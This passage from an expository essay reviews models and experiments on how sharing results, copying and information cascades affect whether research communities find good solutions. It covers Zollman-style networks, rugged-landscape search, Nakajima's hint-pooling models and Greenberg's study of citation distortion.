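When an average batch is strong evidence, the group is very unlikely to be misled, so seeing fewer results just slows everyone down. Larger groups have the same effect because they produce more data. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the complete network succeeded 99.12% of the time and took an average of 20 rounds. The cycle always succeeded but took 1,977 rounds, a delay few communities would accept to gain less than one percentage point.

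Smaller batches increase the cycle's advantage because they are more often misleading. For example, if a new treatment works 60% of the time and each doctor tries it on ten patients, about one doctor in six will see fewer than five successes. Sharing less therefore helps most when there are few researchers, little data and little difference between the methods. This is strange, because people already have the least information in these cases.

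A narrow range of model settings could still describe many real fields. A small field with little data and several plausible approaches seems a lot like a hard-to-check domain. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that nobody knows which settings, or even which model, correspond to a given community. And at Zollman's original settings, a field that chooses the wrong method loses only one success in every thousand trials, so avoiding that mistake is hardly worth a long delay. The case for sharing less is stronger when the difference between methods is large but hard to see in small samples.

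Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner softened their conclusion before publishing it. In their 2016 draft, they called reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation". In the published version, they say their results should lower confidence in the effect to some degree, and they mention two experiments that found something similar.

They still think transient diversity is valuable, since this held in all the models they discussed. But they see better ways to achieve it than ignoring good data. A field can rely on people who keep testing an unpopular method, or it can demand more evidence before anyone drops a method.

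They also looked at a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which researchers sometimes try the method that looks worse. The cycle did better when researchers did this 5% of the time, but the complete network did better when they did it 35% of the time. Sharing everything becomes an advantage once researchers explore enough on their own. As in the original model, these differences shrank when the better method was easier to recognise.

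### What it costs to keep people exploring

In the survey *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that diversity matters only when a problem is difficult, and says this also holds when people search among many possible solutions. He lists other ways to preserve diversity that modellers have studied, such as having researchers ignore part of the community or interpret evidence in favour of what they already believe. These methods have serious drawbacks, since they all delay agreement and some are especially likely to split a community into opposing camps.

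Asking people to explore more has a different drawback. Someone who tests a method that looks worse risks wasting her own time, while everyone else learns from the result without doing the work. Each researcher would rather somebody else did it, so there will probably be too little exploration unless the field rewards it. A group of twenty who all favour one approach can't count on one of them to volunteer to test the other.

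Researchers may also limit one another's influence by distrusting what they hear. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) changes the model so that people treat other researchers' evidence as uncertain. A rule named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey averages what a listener would believe if the reported result were real and what she would believe if it weren't, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Suppose Jill is 50% confident that a method is better, and Ian reports a result that has a 60% chance of occurring if it is and a 40% chance if it isn't. Jill should move to 60% if she is certain that the result is real, and to 40% if she is certain that it isn't. If she is 80% sure that it is real, she should move to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%, or 56%.

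Discounting peers' results could stop a few bad ones from persuading everyone, but it also weakens the influence of good ones. According to Zollman's survey, distrust in this kind of model can polarise a community. The chapter *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2026) reports that discounting evidence delays agreement on the truth. It also reports that ignorance lasts longer in some networks than in others with the same overall connectivity, so counting links isn't enough to predict how well a group will learn.

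### Sharing opinions instead of results

The researchers in Zollman's model see real trial data, and in the long run the data indicate which method is better. People in a hard-to-check domain often lack these advantages.

Part of his argument applies without them. A discouraging opinion, like an unlucky batch, can end work on an approach. If people can learn about the approach only by working on it, the mistake may last, as it could have with interferometers.

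But limited sharing helps in the model only because somebody keeps using the better method until her results convince the others. If no available test favours either method, every batch of results has a likelihood ratio of 1, and more rounds won't change anyone's mind. Sharing less would then preserve the disagreement without helping to resolve it.

Pooling opinions also favours different networks than searching for the better method does. In a common model that Zollman describes, people start with an opinion and repeatedly average it with their neighbours' opinions, and no new evidence arrives. If everyone is equally reliable, the best networks are those in which everyone has the same number of links. The cycle and the complete network therefore do equally well, and the wheel does worse than either. In a ten-person wheel where everyone gives equal weight to each opinion, including her own,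 the person at the centre contributes about 22% of the group's final opinion and each of the others about 9%. The wheel does worse because of this unequal attention, which made no difference in the simulations with trial data.

Assaad, in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (2025), compared several kinds of communication under the same conditions. In his simulation, ten scientists each collected 100 pieces of evidence about one hypothesis. They either shared the evidence, averaged their beliefs, told each other whether they thought the hypothesis was true, or didn't communicate. When everyone interpreted the evidence correctly, sharing it gave the most accurate beliefs, followed by averaging. Scientists who only told each other whether they thought the hypothesis was true generally did worse than those who didn't communicate.

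The rule for handling opinions helps explain this. Every round, a listener gives each colleague's opinion as much weight as a new piece of evidence. Suppose favourable evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and unfavourable evidence has one of 2/3. If eight neighbours doubt the hypothesis, their opinions divide a listener's odds by about 26 each round, even if none of them has learned anything new. One favourable result of her own multiplies her odds by only 1.5, so an early mistake that spreads through the group is very hard to undo.

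Sensible people would give less weight to an opinion they had already heard, so this result doesn't show that opinions are worthless. Assaad's simulation also can't test whether sharing less helps keep some scientists working on a neglected approach, because the simulated scientists receive evidence about the hypothesis whatever they believe.

Sharing overall verdicts can sometimes do more good than sharing details. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates researchers choosing between two theories of combustion. In the older theory, burning releases a substance called phlogiston, so a burnt material should get lighter. In the newer one, burning takes in oxygen, so the material should get heavier. Each simulated researcher kept both theories in mind and could share either what she expected to observe under each or how strongly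 she supported each.

Half of them mostly observed how much gas the burning material took up, and the other half observed how its mass changed. When they shared only their expectations, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers favoured oxygen. When they also shared their support for the theories, both groups favoured oxygen. The gas observers needed to hear which theory the other group supported because they couldn't see the evidence behind that support.

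In this simulation, every researcher began with even odds, and her support for a theory was a running score of how well it had predicted what she saw. Her verdict therefore summarized her evidence, though it left out the details. A colleague's confidence in an untested approach may not be based on any such record. And if the mass observers had been the ones with misleading evidence, sharing their support could have spread the mistake to the other group.

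## Sharing and copying in the search for new solutions

The researchers in Zollman's model choose between two methods they already know about. Research often involves a harder search, in which nobody has yet thought of the best approach. An approach combines a question, a technique, an instrument and many smaller decisions, and there are far more combinations than people could ever try.

### Rugged landscapes

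In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman studied this kind of search with a model from theoretical biology. A solution in the model is a string of yes-or-no choices, and every string has a score. Twenty choices give just over a million strings. The strings are like places on a map, and their scores are like heights. A searcher changes one choice at a time and keeps the change if it takes her higher.

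If each choice affects the score separately, she will eventually reach the highest point. If the choices interact, she may get stuck. Suppose a laboratory can use an old or a new technique with an old or a new instrument:

| | Old instrument | New instrument |
|---|---|---|
| **Old technique** | 6 | 3 |
| **New technique** | 4 | 9 |

Someone who starts with the old technique and the old instrument scores 6. Changing either one lowers her score, so she keeps both. Someone who starts with the new technique and the old instrument scores only 4, but switching to the new instrument raises her score to 9. The old technique with the old instrument is a local peak, a solution that no single change can improve. A landscape with many local peaks is called rugged.

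Lazer and Friedman put their searchers in a network. Every few rounds, each searcher looks at her neighbours' solutions. If any neighbour's solution scores higher than hers, she copies the best one. Otherwise, she tries a small change to her own. On smooth landscapes, groups did best in efficient networks, where few steps separate any two people and solutions spread quickly. On rugged landscapes, groups in less efficient networks ended up with better solutions.

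In the laboratory example, the person at 4 in an efficient network learns about the 6 almost immediately. She copies it and improves her score, but the group loses the only member who was close to the 9. Unlike Zollman's researchers, the people here have not seen misleading data. Every score is exact and everyone who copies improves, but the group gives up the starting points from which it could have found an even better solution.

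Copying can even worsen the best solution a group finds. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, simulated 16 searchers who could all see each other's solutions on a rugged landscape. When they copied, the best solution anyone found was worse than when all 16 worked alone. Their average score was higher, though, because those who would have done badly alone could copy those who did well. The best solution matters more in a problem like finding a proof, where a field needs only one person to succeed. The average matters more in medicine, where patients benefit only if their own doctor uses a good treatment.

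### Copying a better solution instead of the best one

Besides reducing contact, changing whom searchers copy can stop everyone gathering on one peak. In *Better than Best*, Wu (2023) simulated pairs of communities with 100 scientists in each. Both communities in a pair started with the same solutions on the same landscape. In one, scientists copied the best of their contacts, while in the other they copied a random contact who was doing better than they were. Between rounds of copying, everyone tried small changes.

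The scientists who copied the best were ahead early and agreed sooner, but the others usually ended up with higher scores. They had spread out over several decent solutions and explored the area around each. Adding more connections harmed the first community a lot and the second very little. Wu therefore suggests her rule as a more practical alternative to limiting contact.

Copying a better contact, rather than the best one, works less well if people copy in every round. Suppose some scientists have solution B and others have C, which is slightly better. Small changes to B lead to D, and small changes to C lead to E, the best solution of all. If everyone copies the best, they all move to C and eventually find E. If some stay at B and find D before anyone has reached E, the whole community may move to D and never find E. When people copied less often, both groups had time to improve their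 solutions, and copying a better contact beat copying the best in every setting Wu tried.

A scientist who follows Wu's rule never makes her position worse, but she gives up some immediate improvement. When Wu mixed the two kinds of scientist in one community, those who copied the best had higher scores early on and finished at the same solution as everyone else. They were free-riding on the variety that the others maintained. Zollman found the same problem with exploration, but Wu's rule requires a smaller sacrifice than testing an approach that looks worse, because a researcher who follows it only moves to a project that looks better than her current one.

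In *Group problem solving*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo propose a different compromise, a community of semi-isolated groups. Each group can settle on its own solution before hearing much from the others. The paper's simulations suggest that this arrangement could preserve variety while still letting good solutions spread.

*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Pérez Velilla, Werling, Smaldino and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, describes a 2016 experiment in which Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested a related idea with human participants. Participants mixed ingredients into a potion to stop a virus, and they could use successful potions as ingredients in later ones. Some of the best potions required people to combine discoveries from separate lines of work. The fully connected groups each followed one line and never combined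 discoveries in this way, while more than half of the partially connected groups did.

Pérez Velilla and colleagues argue from many models like these that anything that extends transient diversity will improve the solution a group eventually agrees on, though the group will take longer to reach it. Even something nobody would recommend for its own sake, such as copying errors, can have this effect. In one simulation, people sometimes made mistakes when copying each element of a solution, and groups found better solutions as the error rate rose, up to 50%, the highest rate tested.

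### Experiments with human groups

Experiments with people have given less consistent results. *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008) reports an early experiment in which participants guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' scores. Group members tended to converge on similar guesses even when a different answer was equally good. Fully connected groups did best when the problem had a single peak, but when it had several, groups with mostly local links and a few long-distance ones did better, as Lazer and Friedman would have predicted.

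In 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported a much larger study with a contrary result. In 256 web-based experiments, groups of 16 people searched for the highest point on a map, a 100-by-100 grid with one main peak hidden among many smaller ones. People who could learn from others did better on average than people who searched alone, as most models predict. But efficient networks also did better than inefficient ones, even though the landscapes were rugged.

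*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) provides the clearest evidence for slower networks. Brackbill and Centola recruited 180 people with training in statistics for 16 data science competitions. In each competition, participants had 15 rounds to find the best set of variables for predicting something, such as a large company's weekly sales. The sales problem had 14 variables, and so 16,384 possible models. Participants could earn up to $10, depending on how accurate their predictions were.

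The competitions ran in eight pairs, seven with groups of 10 people and one with groups of 20. Both groups in a pair had the same problem and starting solutions. In one group, everyone was connected to everyone else and saw the four best solutions. In the other, people were arranged in a ring and saw only the solutions of their four nearest neighbours. In each round, a participant could add or remove a variable in her own model, or replace the model with one she could see.

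After the first round, the connected groups had an average solution 69% better than that of the ring groups, because 64% of their members had immediately copied the best one available. But they improved very little after that. The ring groups then found 36% more distinct solutions, and by the end their best solution was 20% better on average. They found the best possible solution in four of the eight trials, while the connected groups never did.

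The ring group won all eight trials. If the network made no difference, the same type of group would win every trial less than 1% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. People in the ring groups chose to explore about as often as people in the connected groups, but from more varied starting points.

However, the software prevented anyone from keeping a new model that scored worse than their current one. Brackbill and Centola designed it this way to match Lazer and Friedman's assumptions. The results are therefore good evidence about people who must show improvement at every step, such as researchers in a laboratory that has to report progress to keep its funding, but weaker evidence about researchers who are free to pursue a hunch through a year of poor results.

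In a 2018 experiment described in Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer kept the network the same and varied how often people communicated. Participants in groups of three had 17 attempts, of 50 seconds each, to find the shortest route through a set of points and back to the start. Some never saw the other members' routes, some saw them after every attempt, and some saw them only every third attempt.

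In groups of three, at least one member found the shortest route in 44.1% of trials when members had no contact, but in only 33.3% when they had constant contact. If three equally able people working separately have a 44.1% chance that at least one succeeds, each has about an 18% chance alone, and at least one of two would succeed about 32% of the time. Constant contact therefore reduced a group's chance of finding the best route about as much as removing one member would have.

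Constant contact raised the average quality of the routes but lowered the maximum. The abstract on Lazer's research page, *collective cognition*, attributes the higher average to people using each other's answers and the lower maximum to individuals exploring less. Groups whose members saw each other's routes every third round got much of both the higher average and the higher maximum. Members had time to try different routes before borrowing good sections from one another. Under constant contact, the other members' routes soon contained few useful sections that the leader didn't already have.

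Stafford also reports Bret Beheim's study of 400 years of the board game Go. Players tried a wider range of opening moves as the game spread to more places. The range later narrowed as players joined larger communities, began to play online and learned from superhuman Go programs. This fits the experiments, but it doesn't show that players lost anything valuable, since they may have been right to drop those openings.

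### Why the results conflict

Pérez Velilla and colleagues explain in their review why Mason and Watts's result may not be a strong objection to transient diversity. People in the efficient networks kept trying different things even though they could easily have copied each other. In a related experiment, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer found that players watched what their neighbours did and avoided repeating it. If people preserve variety themselves, a slow network delays the spread of good solutions with little benefit. In Zollman's model, stubborn researchers also did best when they could see everyone's results.

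This explanation is plausible, but it could make the principle impossible to refute. Researchers could credit the network with preserving variety when sparse groups do better, and credit the people when connected groups do better. They can avoid this by measuring how varied the solutions are during the search, as Brackbill and Centola did, instead of inferring variety from the outcome.

What people copy may also matter. In simulations reported in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016), inefficient networks outperformed efficient ones when people copied their most successful contact, but did worse when people copied the most common solution among their contacts. On complex problems, people did best by asking only a few others and copying the most common answer. If those few had no majority view, the person kept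 searching alone. A solution therefore spread only after more than one person had found it, which slowed copying and filtered out some poor solutions.

Akçakır and colleagues offer another explanation, which depends on distinguishing copying from collaborating. Their searchers move around a grid of 100 by 100 squares. Each searcher and each square has one of 100 skills. A searcher can see the scores of the squares next to hers and of any squares within six units that match her skill. When she copies, she may move to her best neighbour's square. When she collaborates, she stays where she is and learns what her neighbours' skills would reveal about the squares around her, much as a researcher might ask a colleague what he would try next if he had her problem.

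A group arranged in a line beat one in which everyone was connected when the searchers only copied, but the connected group won when they only collaborated. Akçakır and colleagues also found that collaborating groups discovered better solutions than the same people working alone, which copying groups couldn't do. But people who never copied didn't benefit from anyone else's success, so the average fell. The groups got both benefits by collaborating first and copying afterwards. In a connected group, one round of copying at the end was enough to bring everyone up to the best solution.

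This distinction resembles the one between direct and indirect influence. A searcher who collaborates uses her colleagues' knowledge to judge her next step, and searchers can learn from each other without settling on the same solution. Akçakır and colleagues cite the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who in 2009 invited readers of his blog to help find a new proof of a theorem. The participants found one after six weeks and nearly 1,000 comments. They ranged from another Fields Medalist to high-school teachers, and made progress by building on one another's attempts.

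It is less clear that collaboration explains Mason and Watts's result, because people in that experiment shared what they had tried and how it had scored, and had no obvious way to give advice. Akçakır and colleagues say it would be informative to limit people to copying and see whether slower communication then wins. Brackbill and Centola had already run a very similar experiment, and slower communication did win. Their result therefore fits well with Akçakır and colleagues' study, but Mason and Watts's result still needs another explanation, such as people deliberately avoiding what their neighbours were doing.

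The model's assumptions also favor collaboration: a colleague's advice about a nearby square is always correct, and searchers give up nothing to get it. When Akçakır and colleagues limited how many people a searcher could consult at once, dense networks and frequent collaboration became less valuable, though the overall pattern stayed the same.

### Three researchers with one hint each

Most of these searchers know how well a solution works before they copy it. A researcher choosing an approach usually has only a hint of how well it will work, and so do her colleagues. In two papers from July 2026, Yohei Nakajima studied what happens when people share such hints. He argues mainly that sharing improves a group's best guess but can remove the independent attempts the group would need if that guess were wrong.

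Suppose exactly one of three approaches to a problem works, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Three researchers each have an independent hint that points to the right approach half the time and to each of the wrong ones a quarter of the time. Each researcher can try one approach and will succeed if it is the right one.

If all three follow their own hints, they fail only when every hint is wrong. The chance of that is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8, so at least one succeeds 87.5% of the time.

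Now suppose that they share their hints and all follow the most common one, choosing at random if there is a tie. They can succeed in three ways:

- All three hints are right, which has a probability of 1/8.
- Exactly two hints are right, which has a probability of 3/8.
- One hint is right, the other two name different wrong approaches, and the group picks the right one from the three-way tie. The probability is 3/8 × 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/16.

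These add up to 9/16, or 56.25%. Each researcher is now more likely to be working on the right approach than when she followed her own hint, which was right 50% of the time. But the group is much less likely to solve the problem. If they instead assign one approach to each person, somebody is certain to succeed.

Sharing hints causes a loss only if it leads the researchers to all try the same approach. They could share all their hints, agree that one approach is the most likely to work, and still try all three.

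### When sharing hints helps

In *When Does Information Sharing Improve Decentralized Discovery?*, Nakajima (2026) gives an exact condition for when it helps to add one more person to a group that acts on a shared guess. Suppose there are *N* researchers. Of these, *s* pool their hints and try one approach together, while the others follow their own hints. Let *e*ₛ be the chance that the pooled guess is wrong, and let *q* be the chance that a person working alone is right. The group fails only if the pooled guess and all the separate attempts fail, so

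chance that somebody succeeds = 1 − *e*ₛ × (1 − *q*)^(*N* − *s*)

When one more person joins the pool, the pooled guess may improve, but there is one fewer separate attempt. That attempt would have failed with probability 1 − *q*. Joining therefore helps exactly when

*e*ₛ₊₁ ÷ *e*ₛ < 1 − *q*

In the three-approach example, *q* is 1/2, so for pooling to help, each new hint would have to cut the chance of a wrong guess by more than half. But two pooled hints are wrong 50% of the time, the same as one, because the researchers have no reason to prefer either hint when they disagree. Three pooled hints are wrong 43.75% of the time. The group's chance of success therefore falls from 87.5% to 75% when two researchers pool their hints, and to 56.25% when all three do.

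Sharing can pass this test with a different kind of hint. The table gives Nakajima's results for three researchers and four approaches, only one of which works.

| What each hint does | Everyone follows her own hint | Everyone follows the best pooled guess | They share hints and try three different approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names one approach and is right half the time | 87.5% | 58.3% | 92.6% |
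| Lists two approaches, always including the right one | 87.5% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Rules out one approach that doesn't work | 70.4% | 59.3% | 100% |

In the first two rows, a researcher working alone is right half the time. But in the second row, researchers can learn a lot by combining their pairs of approaches. The right approach is in every pair, while a given wrong one is in all three only about 4% of the time. Each new pair cuts the chance of a wrong guess to a third of what it was, and the condition only requires cutting it in half.

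A group therefore can't decide whether to act on a colleague's claims just from how often he is right, because his mistakes also matter. In this example, a colleague who can reliably narrow the field to two possibilities is worth following, but one who picks a single favourite and is right just as often isn't. In a hard-to-check domain, however, people can seldom guarantee that they have ruled out only bad approaches. A group that acted on Thorne's label of "not promising" would have ruled out the approach that worked.

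Nakajima calculated the effect of sharing in 177 cases with different kinds of hint and numbers of people and approaches. Adding people to the pool lowered the chance of discovery in 126 cases, raised it in 16 and made no difference in 35. The cases aren't a sample of real research fields, so we can't conclude that sharing is usually harmful, but they do show that a hint has to be quite informative before it is worth everyone acting on the same guess.

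### Sixteen boxes and eight searchers

The effect in the earlier example also appears with larger numbers. In *The Shared Discovery Paradox*, Nakajima (2026) considers a prize in one of 16 boxes and eight searchers, each with a clue that is right 20% of the time. If each searcher follows their own clue, at least one finds the prize 83.2% of the time. If they all open the box that the most clues point to, they find it only 38.3% of the time. Opening eight different boxes at random would succeed 50% of the time. A coordinator who uses all the clues to pick eight different boxes does best, at 85.9%.

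Partial deference does harm here too. If one searcher gives up her own clue to follow the most common one, the chance of success falls by about four percentage points, and it keeps falling as more searchers do the same. Somebody would have opened the box with the most clues anyway, because at least one clue always points to it. In this model, a researcher who joins the favourite approach therefore adds nothing to it, and the group loses whatever she would have tried instead.

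Competition for the prize only partly offsets the harm from sharing clues. If those who find the prize split it equally, a searcher has some reason to avoid a crowded box, because she would get a smaller share. Nakajima shows that if searchers who share their clues all use the same strategy and can't agree on who opens which box, they find the prize about 60% of the time. This is better than if they all opened the same box, but much worse than if they followed their own clues.

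The advantage of following one's own clue depends on the clues being independent. Nakajima also supposes that each searcher may copy a common source instead of getting her own clue. If everyone copies, there is only one clue, so following one's own clue succeeds only 20% of the time, the same as following the group. A coordinator who sent the searchers to eight different boxes would still succeed about 57% of the time.

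Copying can also make the most popular box the wrong one to favour. Suppose each searcher has a 40% chance of copying the common source, which is usually wrong. If six clues point to box A and two point to box B, box B is about 1.2 times as likely as box A to contain the prize. This is because the six clues for box A probably include several copies of the common source, while the two for box B are more likely to come from people who judged for themselves.

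The paradox disappears when evidence is plentiful. If the numbers of boxes and searchers both grow while clues stay equally accurate, the right box eventually gets far more clues than any other, and following the group becomes almost certain to succeed. But with eight searchers and a 20% chance of a correct clue, the right box gets an average of only 1.6 clues, a number that a wrong box can easily reach by chance. Nakajima suggests that frontier science is more like the eight-searcher case.

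The examples also assume that one attempt at the right approach always works. In real research, someone can choose the right approach and still fail because of a faulty instrument or a missed step in a proof. Suppose that each attempt at the right approach in the three-approach example has a 50% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. The results change considerably:

| What the three researchers do | Success if the right approach always works | Success if it works half the time |
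|---|---|---|
| Follow their own hints | 87.5% | 57.8% |
| All follow the most common hint | 56.25% | 49.2% |
| Try one approach each | 100% | 50% |

It now makes sense for several people to work on a promising approach, so assigning one person to each approach is no longer best. Acting alike also does much less harm. If each person follows their own hint, the result is as good as any plan a coordinator could make after seeing all three hints, because more people work on an approach when more hints support it. A researcher who joins a popular approach may therefore contribute usefully if the work is difficult and one team could easily fail.

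### Searching without a score

In most of these models and experiments, people find out almost immediately how good a solution is. Brackbill and Centola's participants had a leader board. Stafford points out that better routes are hard to find but easy to verify, since anyone can see that one route is shorter than another. According to Pérez Velilla and colleagues, the models they review assume, among other things, that people can compare solutions directly and agree on how to rank them.

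Researchers in a hard-to-check domain have no such score, so they can only copy the solution that seems best, perhaps because its author is confident or well known. Copying raised the average score in the experiments because people moved from worse solutions to better ones. Without a reliable way to rank solutions, researchers may move to better or worse ones, and the group loses variety either way. The case for copying is therefore weaker in these fields than in the experiments.

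In *From Individual to Social Imitation*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) simulated a similar problem. Firms on a rugged landscape could adopt practices that were common among successful firms. Some adopted them blindly, while others first assessed whether a practice would suit them. Blind adoption never did better than copying part of a single successful firm. Assessing practices first helped more as the firms' choices became more interdependent. It still worked when the assessments were fairly inaccurate, but not when they were unrelated to a practice's real value. Firms that copied blindly gained nothing from the presence of firms that could assess practices.

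A researcher can benefit from a colleague's idea without a decisive test. A rough judgment of whether the idea suits her own problem may be enough, if that judgment is better than chance. This favours collaborating over copying, because a colleague who explains what he would try next gives her something to assess.

The lack of a score also weakens the case for variety, because a group can benefit from a right answer only if it recognises it. If nobody can tell which of the three researchers' attempts worked, they have to choose by counting the hints. They will then be right 56.25% of the time, the same as if they had all followed the most common hint from the start. If a test will eventually come, as it did for interferometers, following their own hints can still give them the full 87.5% chance of finding the right answer, but somebody has to keep working on each approach until then.

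## How copied judgments produce a false consensus

Counting opinions is a good way to choose between approaches only if people formed those opinions independently. But a newcomer who hears ten favourable opinions can't easily tell whether ten researchers examined the proposal or one did and nine adopted her opinion.

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed that people can copy each other even if they are honest, reason perfectly and don't mind being different. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year. Both describe an information cascade, in which people follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so later agreement adds no information.

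### How a cascade starts

Suppose researchers choose one at a time between approaches A and B, which are equally likely to be better. Each researcher has a private hint that is right two times in three, and can see what earlier researchers chose but not their hints.

1. Anna has nobody to follow, so she goes by her hint and chooses A.
2. Ben can infer Anna's hint from her choice. If his own hint also points to A, he chooses A. If it points to B, the two hints cancel out and leave him undecided, and we can suppose that he then follows his own.
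3. Carla sees that Anna and Ben both chose A, so she knows of two hints for A. Each has a likelihood ratio of 2, which makes the odds 4 to 1. Even if her own hint points to B, the odds fall only to 2 to 1, so she chooses A regardless.
4. Dev realises that Carla would have chosen A whatever her hint was, so her choice tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

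If Anna and Ben had chosen differently from each other, their hints would have cancelled out, and Carla would have had only her own hint to go on, as Anna did. Each pair has a 5/9 chance of matching, so a cascade starts within the first ten people about 98% of the time.

Both hints in a pair are right with probability 4/9 and both are wrong with probability 1/9, so one matching pair in five is wrong. The crowd therefore settles on the worse approach 20% of the time, however many people join it. If 101 people with equally reliable hints chose without seeing each other's choices, the majority would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

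Carla was right to follow the others, because doing so gives people in a cascade an 80% chance of being correct instead of 67%. But it leaves those who come later worse off, because they never find out what her hint was.

A small change in how undecided people choose can greatly affect how often the crowd goes wrong. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that an undecided person tosses a coin. Carla then can't be sure that Ben had a hint for A, and the crowd goes wrong 28.6% of the time. Ben would do just as well by following his own hint when undecided, and if everyone did this, the error rate would drop to 20%.

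A slightly better judge can make a group less accurate by going first. If Anna's hints are right 70% of the time and everyone else's 67%, Ben should follow her even when his own hint disagrees. Everyone after him does the same, so the whole crowd is right only 70% of the time, compared with 80% in a crowd of equally good judges. In a later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) mention that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which avoids this problem.

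The survey also explains that cascades usually don't form when people can adjust their choices by small amounts. If Carla could report a 67% chance that A is better instead of choosing A, Dev could work out that her hint pointed to B. Banerjee's model is an exception because people in it gain only by finding one exact point on a line, so copying someone else's point makes more sense than choosing one close to it. Researchers can report probabilities, but their colleagues mostly see whether they work on an approach.

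### How many opinions a consensus is worth

Real researchers seldom ignore their own evidence completely. More often, their opinions are partly independent and partly the result of shared teachers, papers and conversations. For *n* equally reliable judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

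The correlation *ρ* between judges' errors is 0 if knowing one judge's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if their errors are always the same. If each judge's error has variance *σ*², the average of *n* independent judges' estimates has an error variance of *σ*²/*n*. Correlation raises this to *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*, the same as for *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges.

| Average correlation | 5 judges | 20 judges | 100 judges | Upper limit |
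|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Twenty researchers with a correlation of 0.3 therefore count as about three independent ones, and adding another 80 hardly helps. The formula is exact for averages of numerical estimates, such as how many years an approach will take, but it is only a rough guide for yes-or-no votes.

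People can easily misuse the formula by entering how closely judges' verdicts agree. Competent judges also agree because they see the same truth, as Wright's two-expert example showed. Suppose two judges are each right 80% of the time, make independent mistakes, and consider claims of which half are true. Their verdicts will have a correlation of 0.36. Someone who put that figure into the formula would conclude that 20 such judges count as fewer than three independent ones, when they should count as 20.

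You can only calculate how correlated researchers' errors are if you know when they were wrong. In a hard-to-check domain nobody knows this, so high agreement could mean that the researchers are very good judges or that they are copying each other.

### A claim that spread by citation

Tonsillectomy may be a medical example of a cascade. Surgeons removed millions of children's tonsils without evidence from controlled studies. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that the operation was about six times as common in New England as in Sweden in the late 1960s and the 1970s. Local copying could explain this gap, but so could differences in training or in how doctors were paid.

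In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009), a neurologist, followed one claim in much more detail. Inclusion body myositis is a disease that weakens the muscles. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that discussed whether the protein and its precursors were abnormally present in the fibres. He then classified the 675 citations among these papers as supportive, neutral or critical.

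Ten of the papers had experimental data directly relevant to the claim. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported it, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of these six, independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28. The other seven patients had five or fewer each, though a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to these ten papers.

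Most support for the claim reached later authors indirectly. Greenberg counted the chains of citations between papers and found that 95% of them passed through four review articles by a single research group. Some later papers also stated as fact that β amyloid builds up before other abnormalities appear, citing papers that had only proposed it.

The chain counts exaggerate the distortion. There were 220,553 supportive chains and 28 critical ones, but chains multiply quickly as papers cite each other. Citation counts are a better measure, and they are still very lopsided, at 636 supportive and 21 critical.

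An author who repeats a review's conclusion without looking at the data is deferring to the review, and Greenberg thinks this kind of repetition may have been an information cascade. But he also gives other explanations. Many authors may never have heard of the critical papers, since none of the reviews mentioned them. Repeating an accepted claim also helps researchers publish and win grants. And deference can't explain why the laboratory behind the supportive papers never cited one of its own unfavourable results, despite citing other experimental papers on β amyloid 104 times.

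Greenberg studied a single claim in his own speciality and didn't test whether it was true. He also used citations to infer what the field believed, without asking anyone. His study is therefore strong evidence that a claim can come to look much better supported than it is, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how much of it is due to deference.

### Measurements that agreed too well

Physicists measure most constants of nature many times, so they can eventually compare old values with better ones. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) used such comparisons to test whether physicists had stated their errors correctly. If they had, about 2% of results would miss the true value by more than 2.3 times their stated standard error. Among 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% did. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 measurements each, the proportion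 ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

These figures show overconfidence, but not necessarily deference. A physicist working alone can overlook a fault in her apparatus, and repeating the measurement won't reveal it. Youden noted in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that values from two independent laboratories almost always differed by a large multiple of their stated errors. If the laboratories had been copying each other, their values should have been closer together.

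Measurements of the speed of light in the 1930s and 1940s suggest that physicists influenced each other, because the results were closer to each other than to the true value. Isaac (2022) describes these measurements in *Escape from Zanzibar*. An experiment published in 1935 gave 299,774 kilometres per second, with a stated error of 6. Three more measurements by 1941 gave 299,771, 299,771 and 299,776. The physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence and recommended 299,776, with an error of only 4. The true value is about 299,792.

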